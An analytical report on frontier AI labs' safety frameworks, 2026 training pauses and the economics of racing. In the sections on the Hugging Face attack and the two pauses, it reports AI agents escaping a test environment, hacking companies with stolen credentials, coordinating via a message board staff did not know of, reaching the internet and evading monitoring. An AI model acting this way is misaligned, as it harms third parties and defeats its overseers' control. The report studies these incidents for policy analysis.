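| Protections | Lists of specific controls | Anthropic's own plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| If protections are missing | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which the company defines as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic must delay until it matches them.

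This does not apply when a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic then does not have to delay, but it must still report the risk. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

Anthropic's policy had started to loosen before 2026. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger protections. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to stop. Previously it had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, but it narrowed the requirement just before the company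 had to meet it, when the standard took effect that same month.

Other parts of version 3.0 are stricter. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them. Its Risk Reports must cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. An outside reviewer must assess a report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important evidence from the public version. A named officer must see that the policy has "sufficient resources", though it doesn't specify how much money, staff or compute that means.

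Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological weapons two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's log describes the change only as tracking the threat better, so the new threshold could be higher or lower.

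In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The policy's threshold for highly capable models is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. METR estimated a similar speedup at Anthropic that month, but from a later baseline. If Anthropic activated the part covering highly capable models, the rules on delay now apply, but they probably don't require a delay because OpenAI is so close behind. The release pause that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported at the end of the month would then have been voluntary.

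### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release models with "high" capabilities once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because "medium" described a model's risk with safeguards in place, while "high" describes its abilities before safeguards are applied. A model with dangerous capabilities and effective safeguards could have been released under either version.

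The exception for rivals is a clearer loosening, because it lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company, among other conditions, to first confirm that the risks have really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

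OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service and monitoring instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and pointed to the "critical" level in the framework's first version, which described a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone. Once a lab drops a risk from its list, it no longer has to test for it or have protections ready, so dropping a category can save more work than weakening its requirements.

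Another critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold for critical cyber abilities sounded extremely high, and that OpenAI had left very unclear how much assurance its misuse safeguards had to provide. A lab could then meet the rule with a cheap or an expensive filter.

The rules for models in development are stricter than those for release. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a critical threshold, even if the company never plans to sell it. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

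OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the new procedures in November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal use in which models can operate tools. These rules are demanding, and OpenAI says they slow its releases. However, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so its review isn't guaranteed.

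OpenAI has also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. The change shows how the company wants to describe its purpose, and it could matter if a court or regulator judged the company by that purpose. But it is poor evidence about safety spending, because a mission statement sets no thresholds, tests or required protections. OpenAI introduced its strictest rules on internal models after the attack on Hugging Face, and the old wording played no part in that.

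### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of current models. The framework set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

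Google DeepMind has since mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version covered deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, about five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) also said that it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level, and that its assessments now include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

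The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. Anthropic had loosened its own standard on insiders a year earlier. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk considered the update an improvement overall but found its governance section thin, and noted that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

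Google DeepMind's list of risks and protections has grown, but its rule on pausing may have weakened. Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index said Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

### Does it help if one lab pauses alone?

Anthropic dropped its old pledge mainly because it believed one company's pause might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. The company acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

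Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models existed by the time they finished. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety, and some protections might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND wrote that its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

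The strength of the main argument depends on the kind of danger. If a rival offers a similar model two months into a six-month pause, the pause keeps those abilities from attackers for only two months. This supports Anthropic's decision to tie its promise to pause to its lead over rivals.

The argument is weaker for a model that might act against its developers, because each lab's own model adds to the danger. Suppose four labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster this way. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one lab stops, it falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The pause would raise the total risk only if it pushed the other three labs' risk above about 2.7% each. That could happen if they relied heavily on the paused lab's research, or if they sped up to take its customers. Anthropic would need to show why it expects an effect that large.

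Critics answer that a promise tied to rivals' behavior fails when it is needed most, because a lab has the most reason to skip protections when a careless competitor is close. Similar exceptions at several labs can also trigger one another. If xAI released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements, and Anthropic would have no duty to delay because not all its competitors had strong protections. Safety could then fall across the industry even if every lab followed its own rules.

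Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings, describing it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. He also objected to the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, which he said has no binding provisions on internal use. (OpenAI published a similar companion document for legal requirements in May 2026.) Dario Amodei replied with examples of costly choices, including strict biology filters and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial.

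Amodei's examples show that a lab can be more careful than its written rules require. They don't address the complaint about the rules, because a promise matters most when the people in charge would prefer not to keep it. The old promise had a similar weakness, though, since Anthropic's board could change the policy, and did before the company reached the levels where compliance might have become very expensive.

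Binding law would avoid much of this problem, since a lab that stopped would know its rivals had to stop too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic plans to have its own policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

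### The protections that the rules triggered

Anthropic activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold requiring them. The company credits its safety policy with pushing it to build increasingly accurate classifiers for chemical and biological content, and says some other labs adopted similar classifiers. This is the best evidence that a framework led a lab to spend money it might otherwise have saved, though it comes from the lab itself.

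Anthropic also says it put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", so it kept the old pledge at a level where doing so was affordable. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge at the next level.

OpenAI's framework had its biggest effect in 2026. On 6 August, after tests and expert assessments of the unreleased model Astra, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It strengthened its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards across training, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold, as a cautious rule should require.

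It is harder to say how much of this was due to the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Astra results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for the new safeguards. OpenAI had not rated any model critical for hacking before the attack, so its thresholds did not provide a warning in time.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of AI academics and governance experts to grade companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The panel uses public material and companies' survey answers. The table shows three editions. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a post quoting IEEE Spectrum, and the 2025 grades come from the edition that Fortune (2025) covered.

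| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | Fourth of nine, above a fail |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |

Most of the Future of Life Institute's grades rose during 2025, but the three leading labs' grades hardly changed between the last two editions, even though Anthropic rewrote its policy in that time. One reason is that the frameworks are only one of six graded categories. According to the institute, OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment in 2026 because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more kinds of outside testers. A lab can gain points for testing while weakening its promise to stop.

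In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that these scores don't certify how safely any model performs. They also depend on what companies disclose, and only five of the eight companies answered the survey in December 2025. The index grew from six companies to nine over the three editions, so a company's rank can change because of which others were included.

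These doubts apply least to the grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. In December 2025 every company received a D or an F. Any company with a good plan had every reason to publish it, so poor disclosure is unlikely to explain such low grades across the whole industry.

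## What have labs given up in speed or revenue for safety?

Frontier labs gave up much more for safety in 2026 than in earlier years. Anthropic held one model back for about four months and postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. OpenAI twice paused some of its training and shelved a release. These delays very probably cost the labs money, but probably less than their length suggests, because both labs kept selling their existing models and continued much of their research.

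A delay is better evidence of commitment than a statement because a lab that holds back a finished model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's post of 30 November 2026 proposing limits on superintelligence required no such sacrifice from OpenAI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the post set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

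| Lab and what it held back | Length of delay | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: first Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Not speeding up AI progress | Safety research on the model |
| OpenAI: open-weight model | About three weeks, July–August 2025 | More safety tests | Sales of other models |
| Anthropic: Mythos | Four months, February–June 2026 | Too dangerous for the public | Limited access; other Claude models |
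| OpenAI: some training | Two weeks in summer 2026, longer for the largest run | Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face attack | Smaller runs, research, products |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer 2026 | Claude's unauthorised actions | Other training |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of top models | 11 days, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | Tests of the new defences |
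| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic: next model's pretraining | At least six weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | Security and alignment | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic: some new releases | Open-ended in November 2026 | Weak safeguards against misuse | Updates to Mythos and Fable |

The labs' growth rates give a rough upper limit on the revenue lost to a delay. Todd's projection of eightfold revenue growth in 2026 would mean revenue doubling about every four months. If a delay pushed back all of a company's growth by six weeks, its revenue at any later date would be about 21% lower. The loss is smaller if the company has other models to sell.

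### The first Claude and OpenAI's open-weight model

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Core Views on AI Safety explains that the company used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

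This delay may have been the most expensive in the table relative to the company's size, because Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time, and nobody knows whether it could have served millions of users or whether Claude, released earlier, would have caught on as ChatGPT did.

OpenAI gave up much less in 2025 when it delayed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. On 11 July, Altman wrote on X that the company would postpone the launch, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were public. It released the model on 5 August.

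The three-week delay cost OpenAI hardly any sales because it was giving the model away. It had also postponed the same model in June for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, OpenAI tested how capable an attacker could make the model at biology and hacking by fine-tuning it, a kind of test its critics said it had skipped earlier that year.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited who could use it, saying it was too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access the same day.

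Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Constantin (2026) adds in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company had turned away firms controlled by the People's Republic of China, which would have directly reduced its revenue.

If Anthropic had sold nothing else, a four-month delay at 2026 growth rates would have left its revenue at any later date at half what it would otherwise have been. But it had other Claude models to sell, and some customers had Mythos, so the loss must have been far smaller. Losing its lead may have mattered more, because customers who chose a rival in those months may not have come back.

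It is also unclear how much of the four months Anthropic would have spent preparing the model anyway. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before release, and that whole period isn't usually counted as time given up for safety. The two months before Anthropic announced Mythos probably included ordinary testing, but restricting the model from April to June was more clearly a choice.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's first pause

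In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also attacked four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI acknowledged it on 21 July.

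OpenAI staff gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know existed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

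On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and earning rewards, were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September account of Astra's development. It began releasing Astra less than a week later.

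OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no figure. By the same method, two weeks is worth at most about 8% of later revenue, but the real loss was probably much smaller because OpenAI's products stayed on sale. The extra monitoring could cost more in the long run because it adds an expense to every later training run.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and pointed instead to Astra's critical rating for hacking. Forlini notes that OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. The pause is good evidence of commitment, because OpenAI kept its promise even though doing so delayed its work.

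However, a lab that cared only about profit might have paused too. OpenAI was under outside pressure because it had just hacked another company, and a second attack would have cost far more than two weeks of lost training.

OpenAI has since accepted the possibility of many smaller delays. Its new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens. A count of stopped runs and lost hours would show what OpenAI gave up more clearly than the phrase "great cost" does.

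### Anthropic's pause in the same summer

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, KTVU reports. It then paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models by outside groups and, briefly, its own evaluations. For several weeks, it also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces and computer systems where models practise. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

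*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal that it had paused some training. The pause probably had little effect on Anthropic's products, because it covered only the riskier environments and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The pause may have delayed that model, but Anthropic hasn't said so.

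Anthropic also moved 150 engineers, equal to nearly 3% of its workforce at the end of September, to security, reliability and privacy. Only part of this counts as safety work, because reliability engineers mostly keep the service running, which customers would demand from any software company.

### OpenAI's second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company also stopped using its frontier models internally, which made this pause stricter than the one in August. Researchers who relied on those models to write code or run experiments would have had to use weaker ones.

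OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October after an 11-day pause over security concerns (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so fixing it also helped people outside OpenAI. The company said it hadn't found a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

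These results suggest that the pause was more than a gesture, because OpenAI found real weaknesses and fixed them. But outsiders can't yet confirm that the fixes worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

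On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after company researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's 30 November account mentions no later release.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably among the most expensive choices OpenAI could have made, because it had already paid to train the model. Astra might have competed with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November and which took the top score on Epoch's capabilities index. But businesses don't want an agent that ignores its instructions or exceeds its limits, so OpenAI might have held Astra back for commercial reasons alone.

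### Amodei's November essay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the first long training delay at a frontier lab that didn't follow an accident. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company could meet at the time. It delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

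Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the six-week delay of its latest frontier model "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what the company is doing with the time:

- It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.
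- It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so that hackers will find it harder to steal the weights.
- It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own.
- It is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to make models better aligned, and it checks whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

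The staff moves may be the biggest sacrifice on this list. The 100 people, plus the 150 engineers moved earlier in the year, would make up nearly 5% of Anthropic's September workforce if no one moved twice. That is more than the share Glass.ai estimated for all of Anthropic's safety staff in March. The moves take people from teams that make Claude more capable, so they slow capabilities research as well as speeding up safety work. Anthropic hasn't said how long the reassignments will last.

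Amodei also announced a trial waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, nobody there may use it for research that makes future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety, alignment and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. The rule is meant as a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

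Entrepreneur reported that Anthropic has also postponed some model launches because its safeguards against misuse aren't strong enough. Amodei called the delays "costly", but Scripps News pointed out that the company had kept releasing models, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out only three weeks before the essay, so the hold can't have applied to everything Anthropic had ready.

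### How much will the six weeks cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. In a note to the essay, he acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, which would make up for only some of the lost time (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

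The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks Anthropic's continuing research makes up for nearly all of the time lost by delaying pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and added that this was probably slightly too low. During the delay, Anthropic can still improve its algorithms and run experiments, and its staff can apply what they learn to the January run.

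Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it while AI speeds up its own development. In his model, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges, and the results depend heavily on how much AI systems are speeding up research.

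Lifland's and Amodei's estimates could both be roughly right, because Lifland's is about the danger to the world and Amodei's is about Anthropic's position against its rivals. A rival could release a better model during the six weeks and win customers, even if the date when AI becomes dangerous hardly changes. A two- or three-day setback to Anthropic's growth would lower its later revenue by 1–2%, and a six-week setback would lower it by about 21%. The loss is probably between the two, and closer to the lower figure if the next model depends more on research than on an early start.

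Investors didn't seem to expect a large loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Tech Trenches noted that the stock was joining widely followed share indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus.

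### Was the delay real, and was it for safety?

A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use its chips for later stages of training, so the gap was part of its normal cycle. Another reader replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, given how many lab employees have publicly criticised their employers this year, but it doesn't prove that the pause was genuine.

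The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, is better evidence. In it, the company told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches, which is very sceptical of Anthropic, accepts that the schedule did change, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but adds that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training starts.

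The prospectus also weakens the charge that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. Tech Trenches is suspicious that the company's warnings keep appearing near product launches and fundraising, and that what Anthropic called a risk factor before the share sale became an example of leadership afterward. Anthropic may well have timed its publicity about the delay, but it decided on the delay before the shares went on sale.

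A more serious objection is that Anthropic needed much of this work anyway. Claude cost billions of dollars to develop, so even a company with no interest in safety would want to protect the model's weights from theft. The same security keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and hostile states, which benefits the public whatever the motive. The alignment work and the 14-day wait are better evidence of a sacrifice for safety, since Anthropic gains less from them commercially.

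Other critics think the main benefit to Anthropic would come from regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for frontier labs would let companies with large legal teams shut out newcomers (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Amodei's proposed law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so it would not cover most small companies. But a lab trying to catch up would have to pay for testing, evaluators and waiting periods with much less money than Anthropic has.

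A bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress makes this suspicion more reasonable. According to Tech Trenches, the leaked October draft would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. In his essay, Amodei instead wanted federal law to let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by events. Even if Anthropic hopes to gain from regulation, a waiting period would also delay its own models.

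Rivals have kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the last ranks first on one index of coding agents. Google had disclosed in September that Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, but KTVU's account doesn't mention any pause.

Outsiders could check the 14-day rule more easily than the missed November start. Anthropic could log every job that uses a new model in its first two weeks, and METR's staff inside the company could check whether any work on the exempt list was really capabilities research. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as capabilities research, but according to Tech Trenches it doesn't say that anyone will check the log or publish it.

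## Why might rising stakes raise or lower safety effort, and which account fits?

Stronger AI models give a lab a reason to spend more on safety, because a disaster would do more damage, but also a reason to spend less, because being first is more profitable. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

The public record of short tests and missing reports in 2024 and 2025 is consistent with competitive pressure, while the pauses of late 2026 are consistent with labs responding to evidence of danger. Growth probably explains part of the fall in Anthropic's safety share, and the law probably explains why labs now publish reports on time. None of these accounts explains why labs with the same rivals treat safety so differently.

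### A model of one lab's choice

Suppose a lab gives a share s of its resources to safety and the rest to making its models stronger. It gains a prize V if it wins the race and loses D if there is a disaster. More safety work lowers the chance of a disaster but also the chance of winning. The lab should raise s until one more percentage point cuts its expected loss by exactly as much as it cuts its expected prize.

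All the numbers in this example are invented. Two equally matched labs are racing, and each has a 0.5 × (1 − s) chance of winning. The chance of a disaster is 0.1 × e^(−10s), which is 10% with no safety work and halves with every 7 points of resources that the lab moves to safety. The two effects balance when 0.5V = D × e^(−10s), so the best share for the lab is

s = 0.1 × ln(2D/V).

The share depends only on the ratio of D to V. In the table, capability raises both, but at different speeds.

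| Invented case | Prize V | Cost of disaster D | Best safety share | Chance of disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $100 billion | 6.9% | 5% | $5 billion |
| Danger grows faster | $500 billion | $1,000 billion | 13.9% | 2.5% | $25 billion |
| Prize grows faster | $500 billion | $300 billion | 1.8% | 8.3% | $25 billion |

The safety share doubles in one case and falls by about three-quarters in the other. If the lab's resources also grow fivefold, total safety work rises in both cases, by about a third where the share falls. The expected loss also rises fivefold in both cases, even though the safety share doubles in one, because the lab accepts more risk for a bigger prize.

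The result also depends on the other assumptions. The lab at the starting point would spend nothing on safety if rivals were so close that each point of safety work lowered its chance of winning by a full point, or if safety work were half as effective. A low safety share could therefore mean that managers fear a rival or doubt that the research works.

D covers only what the lab itself would lose. If a disaster cost society $1,000 billion and the lab counted all of that at the starting point, the lab would choose a share of 30% instead of 6.9%.

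### What a race does to the choice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI works safely equals the team's safety level. A team's "enmity", e, measures how much it minds losing. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

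If no team knows anyone's skill, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. In a race of n teams, the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. When µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

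Stronger AI doesn't change this result directly, because the model fixes the value of success at 1 and of disaster at 0. Stronger AI matters only if it changes how many teams compete, how much they mind losing, or how much cutting corners helps. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. The number of frontier labs has grown since 2020, so we would expect less safety under both models.

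Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the length and risk of the last stage of such a race, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field. Three racing labs would finish this stage in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, instead of 5%, would reduce that chance only to about 54%.

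Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the strength of competition so that labs would race that fast. The numbers follow from those judgments, so they can't be used as evidence for them. Gan also holds safety effort fixed, so the paper doesn't show what share a racing lab would choose, but it does suggest that a lab's safety share matters less than the speed of the whole industry.

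Danger can also make competitors more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. They race if the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Either outcome is possible at levels in between. Rising capability could then lead labs to race at first and slow down later.

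The researchers disagree about whether labs should know more about each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about rivals raises the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety level. With two teams and µ and e equal to 1, public information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. The results differ partly because teams in Armstrong's model choose once, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can watch each other and react.

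Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). The paper shows that two firms with this preference may still race until disaster if each doubts that the other would ever stop.

### How much would be enough?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked how much a whole society should spend, so his model has no prize for beating a rival. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1%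 of GDP is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

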